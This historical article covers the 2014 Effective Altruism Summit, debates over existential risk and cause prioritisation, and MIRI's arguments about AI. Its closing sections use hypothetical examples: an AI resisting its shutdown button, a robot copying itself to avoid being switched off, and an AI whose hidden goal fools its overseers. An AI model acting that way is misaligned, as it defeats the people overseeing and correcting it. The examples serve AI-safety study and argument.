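# The 2014 Effective Altruism Summit and its talks on AI risk

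## The 2014 summit: organisers, programme and recordings

The 2014 Effective Altruism Summit was a conference in Berkeley, California, on 2 and 3 August 2014. Leverage Research, a Bay Area non-profit, ran it as the successor to a week-long gathering in 2013. Leverage invited people from charities that worked on global poverty, animal welfare, career advice and the risks of artificial intelligence. By summer 2015, the series had passed to another organisation and become EA Global.

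Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on what they find. They compare charities working on the same problem, for example to find the malaria charity that saves the most lives per dollar. They also compare whole problems, such as global poverty and human extinction, to decide which deserve money and work first, which they call cause prioritisation.

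An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

The effective altruism movement was still small in 2014. Its first survey, that year, found 813 people who counted themselves as members, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*.

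### Three organisations

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, began as a legal umbrella for two projects that, in 2011, wanted to pay staff. These were Giving What We Can, whose members commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Seventeen people voted on the umbrella body's name. According to the EA Forum history, they did not intend it to have much of a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on.

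The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, worked on the danger that an AI more capable than humans might pursue goals that are bad for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Its annual revenue first passed $1 million in 2012, according to *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Frank, 2015), a Harper's Magazine report on MIRI and the people around it.

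Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research to build on a theory of human psychology he had developed as a philosophy student at Rutgers. Frank, who saw Anders teaching at a rationality workshop in 2013, described a Leverage master plan of nearly 300 steps that ended in "an optimal world". The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped fund Leverage.

Leverage also did substantial work to build the EA movement, including a network of student groups called THINK, but Anders wrote in 2018 that it did not consider itself an EA organisation. He called it "EA-friendly" and said it employed many effective altruists and recruited at their events, though he thought most of them would do better to work elsewhere. He wrote this four years after the summit, in a reply that opened with an apology for how little Leverage had explained about itself, so its staff may have described it differently in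 2014.

### The week in a shared house

The first summit ran from 30 June to 6 July 2013, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism*. It had a timetable, but was more like a house party than a conference. Holly Morgan, who had helped to launch Giving What We Can, wrote in her blog post *Effective Altruism Summit* during the event that she was living in a Bay Area house with 75 other effective altruists and was grateful for an extra house down the road at bedtime.

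On the Sunday, eight organisations introduced themselves, including Leverage, MIRI and 80,000 Hours, and the philosopher Peter Singer spoke by Skype in the evening. The second day's post in The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit* series describes Monday's training in applied rationality and the talk by Thiel that followed. The four keynote speakers were Singer, Thiel, Jaan Tallinn (known for his part in Skype) and Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell).

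Many of the summit's guests came from technology start-ups, while CEA's own gathering in Wales drew a good number of philosophers. The Life You Can Save's *The Centre for Effective Altruism's Weekend Away in Wales* attributes this difference mostly to geography. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, wrote in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* a week after the summit that it had been a pleasure to see all the movement's major strands "gathered in one place".

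A transcript from January 2014 offers slight evidence that people learned each other's views at the summit. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the summit.

### A conference and a retreat

For 2014 the organisers split the format into two events. The EA Retreat was a smaller, week-long gathering modelled on the 2013 event, and the "summit" became a weekend conference with room for more people. Ben Landau-Taylor announced both in March on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and, very often, in AI risk. In the post, *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), he told this audience that rationality and existential risk reduction were "more than ever" part of the movement. The copy of the announcement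 on the EA Forum doesn't include that line.

The two copies also give different dates for the retreat. The LessWrong copy has it before the summit, from 27 July to 1 August, and the EA Forum copy has it after, from 4 to 9 August. The *Timeline of effective altruism* gives the July dates but cites the LessWrong post for them, so it adds no independent support.

July is still more likely. The organisers answered applicants' questions under the LessWrong copy, so they had good reason to keep it correct. The EA Forum opened in September 2014, so a post from March must have been moved there from an older site, and an early draft could easily have been moved without correction. MIRI, writing afterwards, named the retreat first and the summit second, which also fits July, though it is weak evidence.

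Most of the other details come from a reminder that the organisers posted a month before the event, *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* (2014). They expected 175 people, which would have made it the movement's largest gathering so far and more than twice the size of the 2013 summit. Places were still open at the time, so 175 is a forecast rather than an attendance figure. The same post gives the location as Berkeley. The event's web page had "San Francisco" in its title, probably as shorthand for the Bay Area, since the 2013 page had it too.

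A ticket cost $600. People who could not afford that could ask for a discount, which full-price tickets helped to fund. The organisers said that none of the organisations involved would make a profit. One reader thought the price sounded high, given what else the money could be used for. Another replied that most business and non-profit summits cost more than $2,000.

Cost was one barrier to attending, and the application process was another. In the *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* thread, an organiser told one applicant that space was limited and "we have to be pretty selective", and advised taking some time over the written answers. Another applicant was still waiting for a decision after about six weeks. By early July the retreat was full, but the summit had places left, and the organisers were now looking especially for newcomers who did not yet work on EA full-time. They may have overestimated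 demand for the larger event or held places back for new people.

The retreat's purpose is also slightly unclear. Anders later described it as the first week-long retreat "for EA leaders", but the announcement had invited applications for both events from veteran organisers and from people only looking to get involved. Leaders may well have filled most of the places, though nobody had advertised the retreat as a leaders' meeting.

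In the reminder the organisers promised people from nine named organisations "and others":

- Leverage, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the kind of workshop where Frank met Anders
- GiveWell and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households
- The Life You Can Save, which grew out of Singer's work on poverty
- Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, the two projects under CEA
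- the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford

The summit's website also listed Animal Charity Evaluators, under an old name that a reader asked the organisers to correct. The list covers a wide range of causes for one weekend, but it shows only who was expected to attend.

### Who ran it

Leverage is the main organiser in every account that names one. MIRI (2014), which took part, wrote that Leverage had organised both the retreat and the summit. Anders claimed both as Leverage's work, along with the 2013 summit. Evan Gaensbauer gave a slightly different account in a comment on DPiepgrass's (2022) EA Forum question, *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* He wrote that several organisations had sponsored the 2013 and 2014 summits and that Leverage was the primary one, but he did not name the others.

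People from both of the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) projects were expected to attend, and CEA took over the series soon afterwards, but no source supports calling it a co-organiser of the 2014 summit. The only 2014 events in CEA's own history are an academic conference in Oxford and the start of the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture with the Future of Humanity Institute.

### What survives of the talks

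MIRI's notice is the closest thing to a programme, but it covers only MIRI. Its staff gave four talks, joined a panel and held "office hours", when anyone could stop by with questions. MIRI reported on the retreat and the summit together, so without a timetable for the weekend, none of the four talks can be confidently placed at the summit. MIRI posted slides for three of them and promised to link any videos that became available, but the page still has only the slides.

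Footage from 2013 is easier to find than footage from 2014. The organisers advertised the 2014 event with a short film of the 2013 one, and readers of the LessWrong announcement shared links to the 2013 talks, especially praising Karnofsky's keynote. Someone searching for video of "the EA Summit" may therefore watch the 2013 event by mistake.

The two summits are especially easy to confuse in Thiel's case because he spoke at both. In the 2022 thread, one commenter searched online and dated the keynote to 2013, and another pointed out that he had given another talk in 2014. Gaensbauer recalled Thiel as the only keynote speaker in 2014, but he was writing eight years later, and a programme is needed to confirm this. He also noted that Thiel had been a major donor to Leverage and MIRI, so the organiser had given a platform to one of its own funders.

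A clip labelled only "Effective Altruism Summit" could be from 2013 or 2014, and its subject will not show which. According to The Life You Can Save, Thiel talked a good deal in 2013 about moving "from 0 to 1", by which he meant inventing new technology rather than copying what exists. He could easily have talked about the same idea in 2014, since his book *Zero to One* came out that September, a few weeks after the second summit. An uploader's date helps, and so does a mention of anything that happened after July 2013.

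### The other conference of that summer

Good Done Right, an academic conference on effective altruism, took place at All Souls College, Oxford, from 7 to 9 July, less than four weeks before the Berkeley summit. The two events are easy to confuse, and several of the Oxford talks covered questions that a reader might expect to find at the summit. Bostrom spoke on "Crucial considerations and wise philanthropy", and the philosopher Nick Beckstead on how a long-run perspective can help in choosing causes. Andreas Mogensen organised the conference. According to CEA's history, CEA hosted it, while Mogensen (2014), in *Audio recordings from Good Done Right available online*, thanked both CEA and the college for their support.

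Mogensen had audio of most of the talks on the conference website by 18 July, nine days after the last session. The website later went offline, and the Internet Archive had not saved it properly. In *Good Done Right*, Stafforini says he looked for the recordings and learned that Mogensen no longer had any. He found most of the talks elsewhere, three on a SoundCloud channel and most of the rest in a collection called EA Talks. He could not find audio of Derek Parfit's lecture, but another reader sent him the text Parfit had worked from.

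Mogensen also told him that the conference poster listed Thomas Pogge, who did not speak, and left out Elizabeth Ashford and Michelle Hutchinson, who did. The poster was wrong even though the conference was well documented and had only eleven or twelve speakers, so the Berkeley guest list, which went out a month ahead, deserves at least as much caution.

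## The keynotes and the argument over which causes matter most

Robert Wiblin and Peter Thiel may each have given a keynote at the 2014 summit. The evidence for each is a comment on the EA Forum.

The comment about Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, comes from a discussion of whether effective altruists should live more normally so as not to put newcomers off. The person who started it lived with their parents and had given up overseas holidays. One commenter replied with the opposite worry, that the movement might grow by asking so little that anyone could claim the name without doing anything. The commenter recalled that Wiblin had covered this in his keynote at the 2014 summit, and used "anyone giving $10 to Oxfam" as shorthand for effective altruism that had become too diluted. The phrase may be Wiblin's or the commenter's own. The commenter also described 10% of lifetime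 income as the movement's standard so far, but did not attribute that to Wiblin. They mentioned that CEA's outreach project was just starting, so the memory was probably only months old.

That conflicts with Gaensbauer's much later recollection, in the thread started by DPiepgrass, that Thiel was the only keynote speaker. But people are more reliable at remembering that someone spoke than that nobody else did, so Wiblin probably did give a keynote. Thiel may have been the only famous guest, and people may have loosely called several talks by members of the movement keynotes, including Wiblin's. *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away* names organisations but no speakers, so it doesn't settle the question.

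No recording or notes have turned up for either talk. Thiel Talks (2021), a podcast archive of Thiel's speeches and interviews, includes his keynote from the 2013 summit. It also has several appearances from the autumn of 2014, including a debate with David Graeber in New York on 19 September, but nothing from Berkeley that August. The archive is thorough, so a recording of the 2014 talk probably never circulated publicly.

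Thiel's 2013 talk is better documented. He argued for going "from 0 to 1". As Morgan reported it, Thiel thought the world would gain more from new technology than from globalisation, by which he meant spreading what already existed. By that reasoning, a laboratory working on a new malaria vaccine might do more good than a charity handing out mosquito nets, though the example isn't Thiel's. Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, given how many animals it had put in factory farms. By Morgan's account, Thiel answered that moving resources from globalisation to technology would be good for everyone, including the developing world, but did not address the animals.

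Thiel later stopped funding MIRI because he disagreed with its pessimism about advanced AI, according to Gaensbauer. In remarks collected in *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel grants that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously" but thinks a society without growth is even more dangerous. He described critics of AI as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" in a private lecture series in San Francisco, according to *Inside billionaire Peter Thiel's private lectures*, illuminem's summary of a Washington Post report on leaked recordings. *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (Smith, 2025) dates the series to autumn 2025.

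### Four focus areas

The best evidence of how people in this circle compared causes comes from essays, a transcript and some emails from between July 2013 and August 2014. None of these is a summit talk, so they show what some people in the movement thought, not what anyone said on stage in Berkeley in 2014.

In *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, Muehlhauser listed poverty reduction, "meta" effective altruism, the far future and animal suffering, roughly in order of size and visibility. Meta work means building the movement and helping its members decide what to do. He put Leverage in this category, partly for its search for "mind hacks" that could make effective altruists more effective. He knew of only one organisation in the animal suffering area. He left out environmentalism because he did not know of many effective altruists who had looked closely at the other areas and still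 thought it mattered most.

He described what people did rather than ranking what they ought to do, and he noted that many worked on several areas because they were unsure about facts and values. But people focused on the far future had an argument that, if sound, would put their area well ahead of the other three.

Muehlhauser first wrote that many effective altruists value future people about as much as living ones, and "therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the far future. A reader objected that someone can care equally about everyone who will ever live without thinking it important to bring more people into existence, and summed up this view as "Make people happy, not happy people". Muehlhauser deleted the "therefore" in response.

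### The argument from the size of the future

The first premise is equal concern, meaning that a person's well-being matters as much in a thousand years as it does today. The second is that there may be a very large number of future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that advanced technology could support a vast population living happy lives across the reachable universe. He concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should care more about making technological development safe than fast, because extinction would eliminate that whole future and a delay only part of it. The third premise is that people alive now can make extinction less likely. Someone who accepts all three can multiply the number of future lives by the change in the chance that they will happen.

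As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that a trillion people will live after this century if humanity survives it, and that a $1 billion project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. On average the project saves 10 million lives, at $100 each. If a malaria charity saves a life for $4,000, the project saves forty times as many lives per dollar. But if the project lowers the risk by only one in 100 million, each life costs $100,000, which is 25 times what the malaria charity spends. The comparison depends on the size of the change in risk, which is too small for anyone to measure.

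Even a tiny chance looks worth taking when multiplied by a large enough future population. Bostrom has since estimated that the stars within reach could support around 10<sup>35</sup> biological humans.

The calculation also depends on two assumptions. The first, which Muehlhauser's reader disputed, is that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. The second is that the future would be good on balance. Nick Beckstead, who had defended the importance of the far future in his dissertation, said in the discussion of Muehlhauser's essay that he had assumed the second point rather than argued for it. Brian Tomasik, who gives suffering unusually heavy weight, thought it reasonable that expected happiness would be 2 to 50 times expected suffering if one weighed pleasure against pain as most people do. By his own weighting, he thought expected suffering would almost certainly outweigh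 expected happiness.

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky had been discussing these questions with MIRI for some time. *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy* (Muehlhauser, 2014), published that February, lists four earlier conversations. The one on existential risk took place in January. In the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky reminded Karnofsky of his answer to a question about existential risk at the 2013 summit. Karnofsky had said that astronomical stakes could become an excuse not to evaluate charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The answer had shocked Yudkowsky at the time.

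Karnofsky said in January that existential risk had far too little funding and that GiveWell would probably do something about it, but he objected to separating it sharply from other global catastrophes.

He drew a curve on a whiteboard to show living standards and human control over the environment. It was flat for most of history and then shot up. Nobody really knows why the Industrial Revolution happened, he said, so nobody should be confident that growth would resume after a severe enough shock. A disaster that killed far fewer than everyone could still end humanity's chance of a great future, so sorting disasters by whether they could kill everyone required more precision than anyone had.

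Yudkowsky replied that if one event has a 90% chance of permanently cutting off the future and another has a 1% chance, the first is ninety times worse, even if both are global catastrophes. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought the probabilities were all low and very rough. He drew one pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each nearly all catastrophe with a thin slice for existential risk. Yudkowsky did not object to either chart.

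They were partly arguing about the meaning of "existential risk". Yudkowsky pointed out that Bostrom's original definition covered a civilisation that survives but never recovers, so Karnofsky's scenario already counted. Karnofsky replied that people did not commonly use the term that way.

The larger disagreement was about how the future would unfold. Yudkowsky expected that both reaching the stars and the main ways of failing to would involve "something weird", such as an AI that improves itself, and that steady economic growth would not necessarily prepare anyone for it. Karnofsky agreed that human-level AI was probably one of the jumps ahead, but he doubted that anyone knew enough to plan around it. He said that people who tried to predict the course of history had a bad record, while people who simply did good things had a very good one. When Muehlhauser suggested that they disagreed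 about how much anyone could figure out about the future, Karnofsky called that the main disagreement.

It affected their views on economic growth. Karnofsky believed that growth made the world safer, because a richer society has more people with the time and money to notice odd problems, and he cited MIRI's existence as evidence. He also thought that when protective technologies get more work than dangerous ones, speeding up both leaves less time for dangerous people to succeed by luck. Yudkowsky answered that money for protection tends to arrive only after a disaster, and that faster progress makes the first disaster larger. He and Muehlhauser also worried that growth would speed up AI more than it sped up work on making AI safe. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* reports that they were much less sure of this than of their basic views about AI.

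Karnofsky most sharply criticised how other people used *Astronomical Waste*. He said they read it and decided that existential risk came first without checking whether the problem was neglected. When he criticised MIRI's strategy, they replied that it was worth supporting "if there's even a chance". He compared this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's name for a case in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

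Yudkowsky agreed that this was bad reasoning, and said that with enough money going into existential risk, the next dollar would do more good at a malaria charity. He also didn't think his own case depended on tiny probabilities, since he put the AI scenario above 50%. He reread Bostrom's paper over lunch and still found it correct, but wished it had included a caveat that existential risk charities might not be the best way to protect the future.

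Karnofsky had a separate doubt about the value of extra lives. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted to remove the dirt, meaning the suffering in the world today, but he thought enlarging the painting by adding lives might add value only up to a point. Yudkowsky thought that a supporter of the local symphony could dismiss GiveWell's arguments in the same way. Karnofsky saw the parallel but wasn't bothered by it. He said that there was far more evidence about Africa, and that at some threshold of evidence he changed his mind.

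Karnofsky ended by predicting that in ten years he would probably see what was wrong with arguments like Yudkowsky's. He later narrowed his work to making the transition to advanced AI go well, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*. That need not mean he came to accept arguments based on astronomical numbers. In January 2014 he thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well, and when Yudkowsky asked whether this alone might explain their disagreement, he said it was possible.

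### Beckstead's posts of August 2014

Beckstead took up the dispute in two posts, on 6 and 18 August. The first appeared three days after the summit closed, so readers could mistake it for the text of a summit talk. Below the post, Beckstead mentioned his recent talk on astronomical waste, but he linked to the website of Good Done Right, the Oxford conference.

In the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead tried to show that the far future matters most without assuming that creating extra people is good. He used a case from Derek Parfit in which a community can either conserve its resources or use them up, which would make life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice affects when people have children, and so which people are born. Those who live badly after the resources run out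 would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed them. Yet using up the resources still seems wrong. Beckstead inferred that the quality of future lives matters, whoever lives them.

He then added a "Principle of Scale": other things being equal, ensuring a better life for N people is N times as good as ensuring it for one. Karnofsky had made a similar claim, writing that he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was. If the future is huge and people today can make it slightly better, that improvement outweighs any purely short-term good. Beckstead called these last two assumptions "the most questionable steps".

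A commenter thought the principle was shakier than that. He or she argued that people have good reasons to believe it in ordinary cases, but that those reasons may not apply to enormous numbers, and that the principle helps make people vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Beckstead replied that he was taking a rule that worked well and extending it to strange situations, and that he would still give this extension the most weight.

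Even if the argument succeeds, it supports improving the course of a future that humanity survives to see. Beckstead was clear that it does not show that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* shows that Karnofsky had already pressed this point by email. He thought the prospect of a future that is 1% better was a reason to make people healthier and more capable in general, for instance through the Against Malaria Foundation. Beckstead agreed that it somewhat supported doing so.

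Yudkowsky asked how mosquito nets would make the long-term future 1% better. Karnofsky guessed that a 1% better Earth might handle the "something weird" 1% better, and added that he hadn't thought about it much. A reader found it incoherent for Karnofsky to be so unsure of this and so confident in malaria charities. The criticism is fair if the case for the nets depends on their long-run effects. But Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky in January that his donors would at least have done some good if their small good deeds didn't shape history.

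Beckstead thought the gap between the two sides was smaller than it looked, and that outsiders would see the dispute as something like one between two factions of Marxists. One exchange supports him. Karnofsky suggested valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's current population, instead of Bostrom's vastly larger figure, and said this led to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead answered that refuges, shelters meant to keep some people alive through a global disaster, would be "obviously dumb" under such a view.

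Then he did the calculation and withdrew the claim. With 10 billion people, preventing extinction would be worth 50 billion lives. A $1 billion refuge that removed a thousandth of a 1% risk would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is twenty times the cost per life in the illustration with a trillion future people, because the future is twenty times smaller, but it is still less than the $4,000 a malaria charity might spend to save a life. Beckstead doubted that real refuges would reduce the risk by that much, but people can investigate how well shelters would work in disasters without first settling how many people the galaxy might hold.

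The movement later shifted towards Beckstead's side. Interviewing him in EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018), Wiblin said that effective altruists had moved distinctly towards existential risk and the long-term future since 2012, though not because of many new arguments.

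## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's talks on AI

Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky each gave two talks for MIRI across the 2014 retreat and summit. Muehlhauser gave "MIRI Intro" and "Steering the Future of AI". Yudkowsky gave "Caring about Many Distant People in Strange Situations", which had no slides, and "Why We're Doing It and What MIRI is Doing". MIRI posted slides for the other three talks. MIRI also had a panel, but did not say what it discussed or who else sat on it.

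The titles don't make clear what the talks covered. "Caring about Many Distant People" could have been about the value of future generations, or about why people's sympathy doesn't grow with the number who need it. But MIRI also pointed readers to two of its earlier posts, both by Muehlhauser, which set out its case for its work at the time.

The 2013 summit also included a talk on AI safety. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, spoke in Oakland on 2 July about the "basic rational drives" of intelligent systems and how to design such systems to do good (Omohundro 2013, *Effective Altruism Summit Talk*). He is known for arguing that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources. For example, even a chess program might break into other computers if the extra computing power would help it win.

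MIRI had practical reasons to attend the 2014 summit. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), written that June, Muehlhauser said that MIRI would do less public outreach and leave most of it to university groups. Giving four talks in about a week fit badly with that plan, but he also wanted to recruit researchers and raise $1.7 million that year. A fundraising event in May had brought in about $110,000, plus $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. The summit fell in the last two weeks of MIRI's summer drive. In *MIRI's September Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2014) reported that the drive closed on 15 August with more than $400,000 from over 100 donors, but he did not say whether any of it came from people at the summit.

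### The case for Friendly AI

MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) includes a short version of the argument, which Beckstead suggested to Muehlhauser without necessarily endorsing it. Its premises are that humanity's future is, roughly, all that matters, that this future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else, and that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make that development go better. The conclusion is that there is a very strong presumption in favour of doing this research.

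Karnofsky and Beckstead mostly argued that the future is important. To explain why AI would dominate that future, Muehlhauser imagined a probe on its way to distant solar systems, launched just before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach for good. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe. Similarly, if machines far more capable than people come to shape the world, better laws or richer countries will matter in the long run mainly through their effect on what the machines value.

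Muehlhauser thought such machines were probably inevitable unless a catastrophe stopped scientific progress first. *Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) likewise started from the claim that humans will not always be the most intelligent agents on Earth. MIRI expected AI to overtake people partly by improving itself. An AI that helps design its successor produces a better designer, which can make the next improvement sooner. Yudkowsky called a very fast run of such improvements "foom".

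In a discussion in October 2013, he explained why the goals of such an AI would probably be bad. The transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make mistakes, and it can notice them and change its mind. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality bites back". Nothing similar happens to an AI with the wrong goal, so one that wants as many paperclips as possible can understand people perfectly well and still want paperclips. Getting the goal nearly right may not help much either. Muehlhauser's example was an AI that gets everything people value right except consciousness. He thought this would leave a future worth nothing, rather than 99% of the ideal.

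Yudkowsky gave a simpler example in a later talk at Stanford, which he wrote up in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Someone tells a robot to fill a cauldron and gives it a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot's expected score is therefore the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose that one more bucket raises this from 99.90% to 99.91%. The robot pours it, because flooding the workshop doesn't lower its score. It may also build more robots to continue the task if someone switches it off, because being switched off would make a full cauldron slightly less likely, not because it has a survival instinct.

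If the robot could only leave the cauldron full or empty, its score would match what its owner wanted well enough. Once the robot is capable enough to find other options, the score no longer matches, so a goal that looks safe in a weak machine may not be safe in a strong one.

In *Why MIRI?*, a profile posted by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser argued for starting research on Friendly AI early. He expected smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner", citing surveys of AI scientists and MIRI's own estimates. He argued that mathematical problems of this kind often take decades, because each result builds on the one before, and that nobody could be sure of much warning. He thought perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on Friendly AI. These researchers asked, for example, how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting its own code, and how to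 give it desirable goals in the first place.

He had other reasons for preferring mathematics. He told Karnofsky's group in October 2013 that technical work attracted academics and very able people more easily than strategy work did. He also thought that researchers would learn some things about the risk only by trying to design a safe system.

Muehlhauser said "the most dubious part of the argument" was the claim that Friendly AI research was the best way to help. He thought better forecasting, better science in general or a larger effective altruism movement might do more. He also imagined a way ordinary aid could do more. Curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, who might handle the century's dangers better. He thought this unlikely, but it resembles Karnofsky's case for mosquito nets.

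Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also disagreed about MIRI's purpose. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a group like it, building Friendly AI itself, while Muehlhauser hoped that would not be necessary. In early 2013 they compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary".

### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky called the meeting, held on 27 October 2013, because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad but weren't sure what the strategy was. The friends were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics post-doc there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spoke for MIRI.

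MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript and a summary the following January. Steinhardt drafted the summary. Yudkowsky felt it expressed several of his views poorly, so he wrote his own versions, which Steinhardt included mostly unchanged. The record is therefore unusually fair to both sides, though none of the participants had fully prepared their arguments.

Steinhardt thought MIRI put too much faith in proof and too little in statistics. He argued that methods that learn from data can cope with a great deal of change, while methods based on logic were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that people can learn from a test only about conditions like those of the test. If someone draws a thousand good balls from a barrel, the next one is very probably good, but a superintelligent AI would be drawing from a different barrel.

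For example, an AI might learn to make people happy because that is its only way of making them smile. Its programmers see 10,000 successes and approve. Then it becomes powerful enough to make smiling faces directly, and covers the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI that confused happiness with a smiley face would have failed long before. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had always distinguished the two, but its goal had been smiles all along and the programmers had misread it.

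This answers the objection as they put it, but it doesn't show how likely such a misreading is. Steinhardt partly agreed with Yudkowsky. He expected an AI to learn what people really want, because that would help it predict what they do, but he agreed that nothing would automatically make it act on that knowledge. He thought developers would have plenty of reason to solve this before AI surpassed people. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, and Steinhardt didn't know of anyone.

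Karnofsky doubted that anyone would need to write down the right goal and press "go". He expected people to first build tools that would suggest a plan and let a person accept or reject it, like a far more capable Google Maps. He agreed that making AI friendly was extremely hard, so he wanted to wait for such tools, which could make the work easier by orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky thought the plans would be too complicated to check. Someone might ask for the code to run a protein factory that could cure malaria, and the code might contain a small new AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei suggested asking the tool what would happen with and without that component, because the two forecasts would eventually differ. Yudkowsky agreed that people might catch the problem this way, unless someone had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because they thought it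 was safer. Steinhardt called that a strange objection. Yudkowsky's objection is a weak reply to Amodei's proposal, but his wider worry was that each safeguard dealt with one danger and left a hundred others.

He also had doubts about a system that only answered questions and had no goals of its own. He thought people could build one, but that it would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI because the system could not help with its own design. Steinhardt and Amodei thought such a system was fairly plausible.

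Much of this depended on whether people could see what an AI was thinking, which Amodei called "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But he thought AI researchers first looked for something that worked, only then tried to understand it, and used it anyway if that proved too hard. Steinhardt replied that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since nobody can debug a system without understanding some of it.

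### Who should do the work, and on what

Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed to become an academic field on the scale of string theory. He believed good academics mainly lacked the habit of choosing problems by importance, and that they would do well on this one if something other than its importance drew them to it. Yudkowsky said that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never asked, as a computer security expert would, how their own designs would fail.

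Amodei pointed out that this was circular. Yudkowsky was judging outsiders by their first thoughts on a subject that hardly anyone took seriously, and whose importance was part of the dispute. Amodei asked for an example from any other field where Yudkowsky had this skill and academics lacked it. Yudkowsky did not give one, and said that he was reporting what he saw rather than claiming to be special. Karnofsky and Amodei had the stronger argument here. People often say foolish things about a subject before a field forms around it, and Karnofsky noted that their thinking usually improves once one does.

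The quarrel confused Muehlhauser, since he spent much of his own time trying to interest academics. He thought the real disagreement might be about secrecy. Yudkowsky estimated that choosing an AI's goals was about 10% of the work, and that building a powerful AI to a very high standard was the other 90%. Publishing research on that 90% could help someone else build a dangerous AI.

They also disagreed about how to involve academics. Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough, because good researchers could turn it into mathematics themselves. Yudkowsky expected to have to do at least half the work on each problem before anyone else would work on it.

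He offered the "Löbian obstacle" as an example. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that makes only changes it can prove safe may therefore be unable to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI saw this as a barrier to safe AI. Yudkowsky said the problem might not matter at all, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start working on. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn what somebody values.

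Near the end, Yudkowsky proposed another problem, which was to design an AI that rewrites its own code but keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky said this missed the difficulty. If an AI's goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks, shutting it down will leave the stack shorter, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the button. Steinhardt agreed that the problem was real but thought others had to come first.

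In the later Stanford talk, Yudkowsky described researchers' attempts to solve the suspend-button problem. Suppose a robot scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely once the button is pressed. If, to use invented figures, its expected score is 0.90 from filling the cauldron and 0.99 from suspending itself, it gains by pressing the button. If suspension is risky and its expected score from that is only 0.80, it gains by keeping people away from the button.

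The obvious repair is to add a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = best expected score from filling − best expected score from suspending

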